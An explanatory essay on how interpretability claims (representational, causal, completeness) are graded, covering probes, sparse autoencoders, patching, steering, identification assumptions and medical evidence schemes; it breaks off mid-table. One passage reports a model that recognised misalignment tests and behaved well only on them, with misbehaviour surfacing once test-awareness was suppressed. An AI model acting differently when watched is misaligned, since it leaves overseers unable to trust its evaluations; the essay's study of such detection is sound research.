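# How interpretability research grades confidence in its claims

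## What interpretability papers claim and what it means to grade a claim

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model. Developers of modern AI write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, but they don't write the steps the finished model follows, and nobody can simply read those steps off the numbers. A researcher who wants to know why a chatbot refuses one request and grants another therefore has to experiment on it, roughly as a biologist experiments on a cell. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reserves the name "mechanistic interpretability" for work that examines internal components and also intervenes on them to establish causes.

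Interpretability claims vary a good deal in ambition. Some researchers report that a model holds a piece of information, some that one part of the model produces a behaviour, and a few that they have found the entire mechanism. Anyone who wants to rely on these claims needs to know how much confidence each deserves, and whether researchers who sound confident tend to be right.

### Inside a model

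A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A single entry in the list (a "neuron") is usually hard to explain because it often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions in the activations (particular weighted combinations of the numbers) that they take to stand for a concept. A circuit is a subset of the model's parts, with the connections between them, that is said to carry out a particular behaviour.

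Interpretability papers define "feature" differently. Barez and colleagues require a feature to both predict a concept and have a causal bearing on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any subspace of a model's internal representations, without requiring that the subspace mean anything. Someone who reads "we found a refusal feature" therefore can't tell from the word "feature" alone how much the paper showed.

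Two of the standard methods only read activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the activations. Its accuracy measures how well an outside observer can recover that property from them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that approximates activations as the sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. It measures which items are active on a given input and how closely their sum matches the original activations. The match is imperfect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million dictionary items, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

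The other three methods change something inside the model and measure the effect. Ablation removes a part's contribution, by setting it to zero, to an average or to its value on another input, and measures how much the behaviour changes. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations and measures how far the behaviour shifts in a particular way. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures how far the second run's output moves toward the first's. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of copying activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" to see whether the output changes from "Paris" to "Rome". If it does, the copied activations carry information that differs between the two prompts. The experiment can't detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

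### Three claims about a model that refuses

Researchers studying how a chatbot refuses harmful requests might make three kinds of claim. A representational claim is that certain information is present in the model's internal activity, for example that a probe can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the activations at layer 20. If they report that removing a certain direction makes the model answer requests it used to refuse, they are making a causal claim, which is about what happens to behaviour when an internal part changes. If they say the model refuses using this direction alone, they are making a completeness claim, which is that the named parts are the whole mechanism, with nothing important left out.

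The representational claim can be true while the causal claim is false. A request about explosives contains words about explosives, so the activations will contain traces of those words whether or not any later computation depends on them. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observed that early work largely assumed that a model uses the information a probe finds. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested this in a vision model they trained to count objects. In the final layers, a probe could recover the count with over 90 percent accuracy from the image patches that contained objects, yet patching those activations no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching one object's activations could flip the answer from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count there only weakly. The experiment is small (one model, 20 pairs of images),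 but it shows that a poor probe score doesn't refute a causal claim.

Language models show a similar but less clean split. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to answer factual statements deceptively. They took an existing probe for truth and used an SAE to break its direction into dictionary items. They ranked the items by alignment with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The tops of the two lists overlapped by only about 12 percent. Ablating items that appeared on both lists flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many items they removed. Ablating items only on the probe's list flipped about 6 percent, and ablating random items flipped 1 percent. Since the items only on the probe's list still had some effect, the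 difference between "present" and "used" is a matter of degree here.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that one direction in the activations of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, separates harmful from harmless requests very well. The cosine between this direction and the direction for refusing is 0.16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A researcher who found the harm direction with a probe and called it "the refusal direction" would have found something real but probably given it the wrong name.

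A causal claim can likewise hold while the completeness claim fails. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing a single direction reduces refusal of harmful instructions, and that adding it produces refusals of harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of refusal this explains, using 11 sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons: some are unsafe, some are too vague to answer, some are beyond the model's abilities, and some treat the model as a person. The directions computed for the different sets typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which shows that it does control refusal, but it doesn't account for all refusals, because the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the prompts in the sets unrelated to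 safety.

When Joad and colleagues built a direction from a mixture of all 11 sets, removing it suppressed refusal broadly. This result is only weak support for the single-direction account, because switching a behaviour off is a poor test of whether an explanation is complete. Cutting a lamp's power cable also stops the light, but the cable doesn't explain how the lamp produces it. Testing completeness requires checking whether the named parts alone reproduce the behaviour and whether anything outside them matters.

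Everyday wording obscures these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues sort claims by Judea Pearl's causal ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. They accept a probe as evidence that "refusal is decodable from this layer", but not that "this layer computes refusal". Researchers also disagree about what "represent" means. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, removing that information hurts the model's performance, and patching can make the model mistake an input for one that has the property. On that definition, "the model represents harmfulness" includes a causal claim, but many authors who write it have run only a probe.

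### What a grade promises

If researchers grade each claim, for example as "strong" or "medium", the natural test of the grades is calibration. Grades are well calibrated when the stated confidence matches how often claims made with that confidence hold up. Similarly, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days with a forecast 70 percent chance of rain.

In an invented example of this test, a group grades 20 claims "strong" and 20 "medium", and other teams later test them all. Seventeen of the strong claims survive (85 percent), compared with 9 of the medium claims (45 percent). The grades are evidently related to whether claims survive, because if they weren't, a gap at least this wide would occur only about 2 times in 100.

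It is harder to say whether the grades are calibrated, because "strong" doesn't specify a rate. If the group had said beforehand that "strong" meant about an 85 percent chance of surviving, 17 survivors out of 20 would match. If it had said 95 percent, the expected number would be 19, and 17 would start to look like overconfidence. But even if each claim had a 95 percent chance, 17 or fewer would survive about one time in 13, so 20 claims are too few to settle the matter. A reader who took "medium" to mean "more likely right than wrong" would have been wrong slightly more often than right.

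Calibration alone also doesn't make a grade useful. Across both groups, 26 of the 40 claims survived, so a grader who gave every claim a 65 percent chance of surviving would have been perfectly calibrated, but those grades wouldn't have helped anyone choose between the claims.

All of this arithmetic starts from the 17 and the 9. Without a record of outcomes, a grade is an opinion, perhaps a well-informed one, and nobody can tell whether it is too high or too low. The record has to include the failures. The choice of which claims to test also affects the survival rate, which will come out too low if other teams retest only findings they already doubt.

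Interpretability has few such records. Barez and colleagues criticize the field for relying on hand-picked examples, leaving out negative results and reporting little about reproducibility. Sharkey and colleagues write that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace", and they cite convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false. Those cases show that failures happen, but calculating a failure rate would also require the total number of interpretations tested. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for continuous, shared reviewing of findings, with tools for tracking which claims rest on which assumptions. That would begin to build the missing record, though Barez and colleagues describe the discussion so far as largely conceptual.

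### Confidence in a result and confidence in its meaning

The invented example didn't specify what it takes for a claim to "survive". It could mean that another team repeats the experiment and gets the same numbers, or that the team finds the original interpretation of those numbers is correct. The first bears on confidence in the result and the second on confidence in the interpretation. A single grade can easily hide high confidence in one and low confidence in the other.

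In interpretability research, the data are unusually easy to separate from their interpretation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a neural network is a mathematical function that researchers can observe exactly, so experiments on it are perfectly reproducible, which a biologist's never are. Researchers can still agree on the data and the statistics but disagree about what the data mean, because they hold different background theories.

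A finding that reproduces perfectly with the same model, inputs and settings may still not recur on fresh inputs. Tiwari and colleagues repeated their experiment by ranking the dictionary items on half of their statements and ablating them on the other half. Ablating items on both lists flipped 12 percent of answers, compared with 8.5 percent for items on the probe's list alone and 1 percent for random items. The order stayed the same, but the gap was much narrower than in the paper's headline result of 27 versus 6 percent, partly because the 27 percent came from removing 54 items at once and the repeat removed 28. A careful grader would put more confidence in the order than in the size of the gap.

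The same experiment shows how a result can be correct while its interpretation is wrong. When the researchers removed certain items from a model instructed to deceive, 86 of its answers to 800 statements changed from True to False and only 4 changed the other way. Accuracy did not rise above its starting level of 40 percent. The researchers interpret this to mean that the items carry evidence for answering "True", and that without them the model shifts toward "False" whatever the facts are. Someone who knew only that the answers had changed might wrongly conclude that removing the items had removed the deception and left an honest model, and replicating the changes would not reveal the mistake.

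Sharkey and colleagues describe a starker case from work on BERT, an older Google language model. People read the texts that most strongly activated a given direction and wrote down what the direction seemed to mean. Their answers differed greatly depending on which collection the texts came from, though each answer could look solid to anyone who used only one collection.

Suppose that removing a direction cuts the chatbot's refusals from 95 in 100 to 5. The direction might carry the judgement that a request is harmful, the decision to decline, or just the apologetic style in which the chatbot declines. Rerunning the experiment will give the same result each time, so it can't show which reading is right. Removing the direction and then asking the chatbot whether requests are harmful might help distinguish them. Its answers should get worse if the direction carries the judgement of harm, and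 stay the same if it carries only the apologetic style.

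## What each kind of experiment can support

A single experiment, such as the one that cut a chatbot's refusals from 95 in 100 to 5, strongly supports some conclusions and barely supports others. Causal inference, the study of when data justify claims about causes, offers a way to sort those conclusions before grading them. The case for grading by type of evidence rests on two of its ideas. The first is that causal questions come at different levels, and evidence that answers a lower-level question doesn't answer a higher-level one. The second is that the results of even the right kind of experiment may fit several explanations.

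### The causal ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions of association are about whether A and B go together, and questions of intervention are about whether changing A changes B. Counterfactual questions are about whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been different. Joshi and colleagues apply all three to refusal, writing h for what the model represents at some layer and y for whether it refuses.

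An associational experiment tests whether a layer's activation h predicts refusal y, meaning p(y | h) ≠ p(y). Suppose a model refuses half the prompts in a collection, but 90 percent of those with a high reading along some direction in h. Refusal can then be decoded from this layer, but something earlier in the network could be causing both the high reading and the refusal.

At the second level, the researcher overwrites h with a chosen value h′, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and compares p(y | do(h := h′)) with the ordinary rate p(y). The "do" means that the researcher set the value rather than just observing it. This matters because a variable can predict an outcome without causing it. A low barometer reading predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring one. A positive result shows that intervening on h changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't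 show that h is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

The counterfactual question starts from one observed run, in which prompt x₀ produced activity h₀ and a harmful answer y₀. The researcher looks for replacement activity h′ that would have made the model refuse in that run, written y_{h←h′}(x₀) = refusal. Finding it supports a claim about that run, but extending the claim to other prompts requires further assumptions.

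The difference between the second and third levels is easy to miss because both involve an edit. If an edit leaves the refusal rate on 100 prompts at exactly 50 percent, it may have changed none of the answers, or it may have flipped all 100, 50 in each direction.

### When the evidence fits several explanations

Three terms from causal inference describe the second problem. An estimand is the quantity whose exact value would answer the question. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't tell apart. An estimand is identifiable if every hypothesis in the equivalence class gives it the same value. For example, if we know only that two numbers add up to 10, their average is identifiable (it is 5), but the first number isn't, since 1 and 9 fit as well as 4 and 6.

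New kinds of experiment can shrink an equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

Sparse autoencoders show how a good score can leave the meaning of a feature open. Training an SAE typically minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

averaged over many inputs, where a is the original activations, â is the SAE's reconstruction, the zᵢ are the strengths of the dictionary items, and λ sets how heavily activity counts against the score. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few items weakly. Neither refers to meaning. On the first term alone, an encoder that stores p + q and p − q does exactly as well as one that stores p and q, because the decoder can undo the mixing.

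The second term rules out many such mixtures, but it can also favour a wrong one. Suppose all the French text in the training data is legal and all the legal text is French. A single item for "French legal text" then reconstructs the activations as well as separate items for "French" and "legal", at a lower penalty. A researcher who labels that item "French" has guessed, and only text that is French but not legal, or legal but not French, could show whether the guess is right. Joshi and colleagues point to methods that provably recover concepts, up to their order and scale, when the training data vary the concepts enough. That guarantee covers only what the SAE has recovered, and testing whether the model computes with it requires an intervention.

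Steering is an intervention, and it has its own version of the problem. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short argument from linear algebra. For small edits, adding a vector v at strength α changes the model's output scores by roughly αJv, where J is a matrix recording how each output score responds to each activation. If there is a vector w that the later layers ignore, so that Jw = 0, then J(v + w) = Jv. Steering with v and steering with v + w produce the same outputs although they point in different directions, and nothing in the outputs shows which of them, if either, the model uses when nobody is steering it. (J changes from prompt to prompt, so w has to be invisible on all of them for the argument to hold in general.)

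Their experiments support this less firmly than the algebra does. They steered two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, towards five traits such as formality and politeness, then added random perpendicular vectors and scored the resulting text with classifiers. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 that they treat as negligible. But in a separate test across different types of prompt, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods. One pair pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54, yet the scores differed by only 0.19. The difference would also be small if neither vector had much effect.

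In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how far different vectors moved the model's raw next-token scores. A vector perpendicular to the steering vector and equally long moved the scores 54 to 84 percent as far as the steering vector did in Llama, and 85 to 105 percent as far in Qwen. If the later layers had ignored the perpendicular vector, the scores would not have moved. The perpendicular vectors changed the text in ways the classifiers didn't detect, so "equivalent" here means "similar in formality" or "similar in politeness". The result still undercuts the common inference from "adding this vector makes the model more polite" to "this vector is how the model represents politeness", because several quite different vectors also make it more polite.

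### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu (2026) make this concern specific in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, which lists the main identification assumptions for four families of method. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold before a result supports one causal conclusion over its rivals. Three of the families appeared in the previous section. The fourth is causal abstraction, in which a researcher proposes a simple algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the model's activations, and checks whether swapping values between two inputs has the same effect in the algorithm and in the model.

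| Method | What has to be true | Usual evidence | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The circuit covers every causal path (circuit completeness). Patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits (pathway exclusivity). The score reflects the property of interest (metric sufficiency). | The output changes after patching | The effect may travel along a dormant or parallel path |
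| Sparse autoencoders | The dictionary matches the model's own features (dictionary basis recoverability). Features don't split into simpler ones (atomicity). Each stands for one concept (monosemanticity). None that matters is missing (feature completeness). | Behaviour changes when researchers activate a feature | A feature can affect behaviour without being a basic unit |
| Causal abstraction | The match holds up under intervention (alignment faithfulness). The search found a real match (optimization validity). | A high alignment score | The search can learn a spurious match |
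| Probing with ablation | The information sits in a few neurons or a small subspace (causal locality). Ablation removes all of it (intervention completeness). The change in behaviour reflects the concept (behavioural sufficiency). | Behaviour changes, or doesn't, after ablation | No change may mean that the information is spread out |

Lin and Liu's slogan, "Validation is not identification", refers to the gap between the second and third columns. An experiment validates an explanation when it comes out as the explanation predicted, but identification requires a reason to think that rival explanations would have predicted something else. Their main example is 2024 work by Makelov and colleagues, who patched what looked like the right direction for a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour. Activating a perpendicular direction in the same subspace produced the same change, so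 the good patching score didn't single out the feature's direction.

The most thorough demonstration comes from networks small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking whether either input is true while the other is false. These algorithms always give the same output but differ in their intermediate steps, so it seems that an experiment on those steps should show which one a network uses.

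Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on a small XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Both achieved perfect causal alignment at several different places in the network. Starting from the network instead of an algorithm, they found many circuits that reproduced its output without error, and many consistent interpretations of a single circuit. These explanations conflict because they attribute the same behaviour to different computations, or to the same computation in different places. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail, and richer tasks may eliminate more candidates. But nobody can list all the candidates in a large model, so a researcher who finds one explanation with an excellent score doesn't know how many others would have scored as well.

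Lin and Liu's remedy is disclosure. Under their rule, a paper should:

1. State in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or a claim of association.
2. Name the identification strategy behind any causal claim in the abstract.
3. Include a numbered section of identification assumptions, saying what each one asserts, why it is plausible and what evidence there is for it.
4. For each core assumption, give a test that could refute it, an analysis of how the conclusions shift if it is violated, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
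5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the key assumptions fail.

They borrow this practice from econometrics, where papers routinely state the assumptions under which, for example, a correlation between schooling and wages reveals the effect of schooling. None of the 30 papers in their larger audit had a section dedicated to such assumptions. To the objection that these sections would become boilerplate, they respond that reviewers should look for substantive assumptions and real tests. They also exempt papers that avoid causal language, which seems right, though it lets authors skip the section by rewording their claims.

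The comparison with econometrics is imperfect. An economist needs assumptions even to estimate the effect of schooling on one group of people, because nobody can observe the same people both with and without the schooling. An interpretability researcher can run the same model on the same prompts with and without an edit, and so measure the edit's effect directly. The claim "Removing this direction cut refusals on these 100 prompts" doesn't depend on circuit completeness or on most of the other conditions in the table. Those conditions are needed when the researcher also claims that the direction is the mechanism or that it represents harmfulness. A useful disclosure section would therefore attach each assumption to the sentence that needs it. Otherwise readers may discount a solid measurement because of doubts about its interpretation.

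### Rerunning the same prompt

Joshi and colleagues write that counterfactual claims about models, which are at the top of the causal ladder, "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". In medicine, such claims are hard to verify because a patient who took a drug and recovered can't go back and not take it. That obstacle doesn't apply to a language model, since its internal computation on a given prompt is deterministic and researchers can rerun it with and without an intervention.

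A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a separate program then picks one at random. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out that two causal models can agree about the result of every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals, and that this random choice creates that problem.

For example, suppose a model starts its answer with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and an edit lowers the chance of "Sorry" from 90 percent to 40 percent. The program picks the word using a random number between 0 and 1, which is the same before and after the edit. If the program always assigns the bottom of the range to "Sorry", it picks "Sorry" for numbers below 0.9 before the edit and below 0.4 after it. Of the runs that began with "Sorry", four in nine (44 percent) would still have done so with the edit.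 If the program instead assigns the bottom of the range to the likelier word, then after the edit it picks "Sure" for numbers below 0.6 and "Sorry" for numbers above. Only numbers between 0.6 and 0.9 give "Sorry" both times, so three in nine (33 percent) of the runs that began with "Sorry" would still have done so, and every run that began with "Sure" would have switched to "Sorry".

Both programs give "Sorry" 90 percent of the time before the edit and 40 percent after it, so comparing these rates can't tell them apart. This fits a general requirement in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) that averaging the individual counterfactual outcomes must give the intervention's overall effect, since different sets of individual outcomes can have the same average.

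Ravfogel and colleagues settle the matter by assuming that the program adds an independent random amount, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to each token's score and then picks the highest total. This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly and gives 44 percent in the example above. They defend the choice by citing precedent and simplicity, and acknowledge that alternatives exist. The method lets them compare a sentence with the version the edited model would have written under the same random draws. They found that edits aimed at one property, such as gender, also changed unrelated completions.

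Someone who runs the model, however, doesn't have to assume anything about the program, because they can look up how it picks tokens and save the random draws. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) makes the related point that recovering the noise behind a text requires bookkeeping during generation. With the saved draws, or with a program that always picks the likeliest token, anyone can check what the model would have written after a specified edit. This check is impossible only for text that was sampled without saving the draws.

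Standard patching can answer counterfactual questions about a network's activations because the network's weights provide a structural model, meaning a full account of how every variable depends on the others. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) treats a language model this way, as a deterministic causal model whose variables are the dimensions of its hidden vectors. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching lacks a structural model and so can't answer such questions. In their example, a language model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what it would have output if its layer-5 activations had been the ones it computes for "The Colosseum is in". Copying those activations across and running the remaining layers answers the question. Joshi and colleagues' own coding rules for classifying methods put patching on a single prompt at the counterfactual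 level, which is hard to square with their argument.

Counterfactual questions are hard to answer when they are about concepts. To answer "If the model hadn't recognised this request as harmful, would it have answered?", for example, a researcher has to decide which edit counts as not recognising harm. The edit might set the value along a direction to zero, set it to its average, or replace it with the value from a harmless request. These three edits may give different answers on the same prompt. Each answer is correct about its own edit, but rerunning the model can't show which edit matches the question. An edit may also put the network into a state that no real prompt produces, in which case the result reflects the procedure as much as the part under study.

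A grader who relied on the ladder alone would therefore worry about the wrong step. Getting from an average effect to an effect on one prompt takes one more run of the network. The evidence is usually too weak to support the step from "this edit" to "this concept", or from "a circuit" to "the circuit". These are problems of identification. Joshi and colleagues recognise this for uniqueness, which they describe as a failure to rule out alternatives rather than a mismatch of levels.

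### Usefulness as the standard

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are objective tasks that researchers can attempt on today's models and that track progress towards a larger safety goal. They consider a proxy good if succeeding at it would change a researcher's mind about how close the larger goal is.

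Experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) led Nanda's team to test its work on objective tasks. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and at first measured progress by how accurately an SAE of a given sparsity could reconstruct activations. It improved that accuracy without learning whether SAEs were useful, and learned much more once it tried them on tasks. For instance, the team had expected classifiers built on SAE features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they generally did not. Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that testing on an objective task helps keep findings true, and that choosing the task well also helps keep them useful.

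Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0 percent on the company's existing tests for misaligned behaviour, but it was recognising the tests and behaving well on them. Anthropic researchers computed the difference in activations between prompts that suggested a test and prompts that suggested a real user. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations as it ran, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8 percent. They did not need to reverse-engineer the model or prove that the vector was its only representation of being tested.

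Joshi and colleagues reply that the pragmatic standard relies on identification, which it tries to avoid. Identification means ruling out explanations that would succeed on a proxy task but fail elsewhere, and success on the proxy is informative about other situations only if it rules them out. On their account, the SAE classifiers failed on unfamiliar data because the training data did not determine which features should carry over.

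The Sonnet example gives this reply some support. In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might itself contain concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it produced the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They don't believe this happened, but call it an important confounder to check for. Either way, the edited model misbehaves 8 percent of the time on these tests. But a safety team cares about whether the model would misbehave if it didn't know it was being tested, and the experiment supports that claim only under the identification assumption that the vector removed awareness of the test and little else.

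The reply also has a weakness, because Joshi and colleagues say that their framework makes such failures predictable but leave it to future work to show that it can predict them in advance. So far they have mostly explained failures that others had already found by testing. Nanda and colleagues' version of a proxy task is also broader than the name suggests, since it can be as simple as using a hypothesis to predict an intervention's effect and then checking the prediction. If rival hypotheses don't imply the same effect, this kind of proxy task is a form of identification.

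The pragmatic view is weakest on how to tell when a proxy has stopped tracking the real goal. Nanda and colleagues warn that optimising hard for a proxy can defeat its purpose. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" would pass a benchmark made of such admissions but miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own work and to test on different data. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a broadly favourable review, objects that Nanda and colleagues never explain how a researcher would notice that a proxy had silently failed. Yogesh, a harsher critic, argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving performance on the metric.

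How a claim should be graded depends largely on what it will be used for. A team that wants to catch harmful requests in this month's traffic can test a probe on that traffic and needs little theory about what the probe detects. No test the team can run today can confirm that the same probe will work on next year's model, or on people actively trying to evade it. For claims like these, it helps to write down in advance what would have to stay the same for the probe to keep working.

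### Choosing the variables

Causal inference can't tell researchers which variables to study, so they have to define those first. For example, epidemiologists can't give a single answer to whether obesity causes death until they specify what changes a person's weight, because diet, surgery and illness may affect survival differently. The question "Does this direction cause refusal?" is vague in the same way until researchers specify how they change the direction and what counts as refusal.

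Suppose after an ablation, 5 answers in 100 contain an apology, while 30 contain no usable instructions. The ablation almost eliminated refusal if refusing means apologising, but left nearly a third of refusals in place if it means not helping. No formula shows which definition is right. Naming the direction raises the same issue. Joshi and colleagues note that a label such as "honesty" depends on the examples a researcher used to find the feature. If the honest examples were also the formal ones, "formality" would fit the data just as well.

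This objection counts against treating causal methods as a guarantee of objectivity, but it doesn't make the results arbitrary, because the model can still fail the test once a researcher has fixed a definition. Definitions do need to be as open to inspection as the code. Researchers could publish their definition of refusal with a sample of hand-labelled answers. A critic who thinks a vague, useless answer is a refusal could then relabel the sample and check whether the causal claim still holds.

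## Grading schemes borrowed from medicine

Researchers who agree on what a claim means and which assumptions it needs can still disagree about how much to believe it. Doctors and epidemiologists have graded evidence about causes for sixty years, and some interpretability researchers now borrow their methods. The most detailed attempt is Mechanistic Validity, an online framework from 2026 that sorts claims about neural networks into five tiers. Its cited sources include two medical schemes, Austin Bradford Hill's considerations on causation and GRADE.

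### Hill's nine considerations

Hill was a British statistician who had helped show that smoking causes lung cancer. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), he asked when a doctor may conclude that an association between an illness and something in the environment is causal, and he listed nine things to consider.

| Consideration | What to ask | An example from Hill |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the illness among exposed people? | Chimney sweeps died of scrotal cancer about 200 times as often as workers with no special exposure to tar or mineral oils |
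| Consistency | Have different people found the link in different places and by different methods? | 36 studies of two different designs linked smoking with lung cancer |
| Specificity | Does the link hold only for particular people and illnesses? | Nickel refiners had extra cancers of the lung and nose, but not of other organs |
| Temporality | Which came first? | A diet may cause a disease, or early disease may change the diet |
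| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more illness? | Lung cancer deaths rise with the number of cigarettes smoked daily |
| Plausibility | Does known biology explain the link? | Eighteenth-century biology couldn't explain the sweeps' cancers |
| Coherence | Does the link fit the known facts about the disease? | Lung cancer became more common as smoking did |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure reduce the illness? | A factory cuts the dust in a workshop |
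| Analogy | Has something similar done similar harm? | After thalidomide, slighter evidence against another drug in pregnancy would be enough |

Hill did not mean these as rules, and wrote that "none can be required as a *sine qua non*". His best illustration is a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, compared with one expected from national rates, and 11 died of nasal cancer, compared with an expected fraction of one. Hill knew of no similar study, and nobody had identified the chemical responsible. He still saw no difficulty in concluding that the work caused the cancers, because the excess was so large and so specific.

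Hill also warned that repeating a study exactly may add little. Suppose researchers ask ulcer patients and hernia patients about recent crises at home. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital for a perforated ulcer, but he can put off a hernia operation. The ulcer patients will therefore report more crises even if crises don't cause ulcers, and repeating the study will reproduce the error. Hill put more weight on similar results from quite different methods. Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, finds it ironic that the lecture became famous as a checklist of criteria.

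### GRADE

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a common way of rating medical evidence that the GRADE Working Group began developing in 2000, according to its *GRADE Handbook*. Reviewers first define the question and the outcomes that matter to patients, then rate the evidence at one of four levels. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* defines these levels by how far the true effect may be from the estimate. "High" means the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is similar to the estimate, and "moderate" means they think it is probably close. "Low" means the true effect might be markedly different from the estimate, and "very low" means it probably is.

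Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers move it down for any of five reasons:

- The studies had flaws in their design or conduct.
- The estimates are imprecise.
- Results vary between studies.
- The evidence is indirect, for example because the studies measured a different outcome from the one in question.
- Studies with unwelcome results probably went unpublished.

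Raters can move the rating up if the effect is very large, if there is a dose-response gradient, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. The evidence on smoking would start at low, since nobody randomised people to smoke, but would then move up. In Hill's figures, the annual death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 among non-smoking doctors, and about 8, 20 and 32 times as high among light, medium and heavy smokers.

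GRADE ratings still require judgment. According to BMJ Best Practice, two people rating the same evidence might reasonably disagree about its certainty. GRADE adds a record of their reasons, so a reader can see whether they disagree about, say, imprecision or indirectness.

### The arrhythmia trial

Neither scheme gives much weight to knowing how a cause works. Hill was convinced that "we cannot demand" biological plausibility, because it depends on what biologists know at the time. He quoted a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it absurd to blame typhus on the vermin on sick passengers' bodies, though lice do carry the disease. GRADE's two starting points are both for studies of patients, not for reasoning about mechanisms. The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence, another widely used scheme, puts such reasoning at the lowest of its five levels.

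The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard example. Heart attack survivors whose hearts produce many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed them to prevent deaths. The trial randomised only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the extra beats. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (8.3 versus 3.5 percent).

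The doctors were right that extra heartbeats predicted death and that the drugs suppressed those beats, but they had not tested their assumption that suppressing the beats would save lives.

Interpretability researchers can't simply rank mechanisms last, because they are trying to establish mechanisms. The trial's lesson applies when they infer from a mechanism how a model will behave in use. A developer who finds a direction associated with deception, and confirms that an edit removes it, has about as much evidence as the cardiologists had. The developer would still need to measure whether the edited model deceives people less often.

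### Five tiers for claims about models

Mechanistic Validity is mainly for claims that a component of a model implements a particular computation. Its *Verdicts* sets out the tiers for grading claims. To enter a tier, a claim must meet all the conditions of that tier and of every tier below it.

| Tier | Main evidence it adds | An example from the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A defined entity, a prediction that could fail, and one measurement | A probe that reads a grammatical property with 90 percent accuracy |
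| 2. Causally suggestive | Ablating the parts changes the behaviour substantially, and by more than ablating a random set of the same size | Most published circuits |
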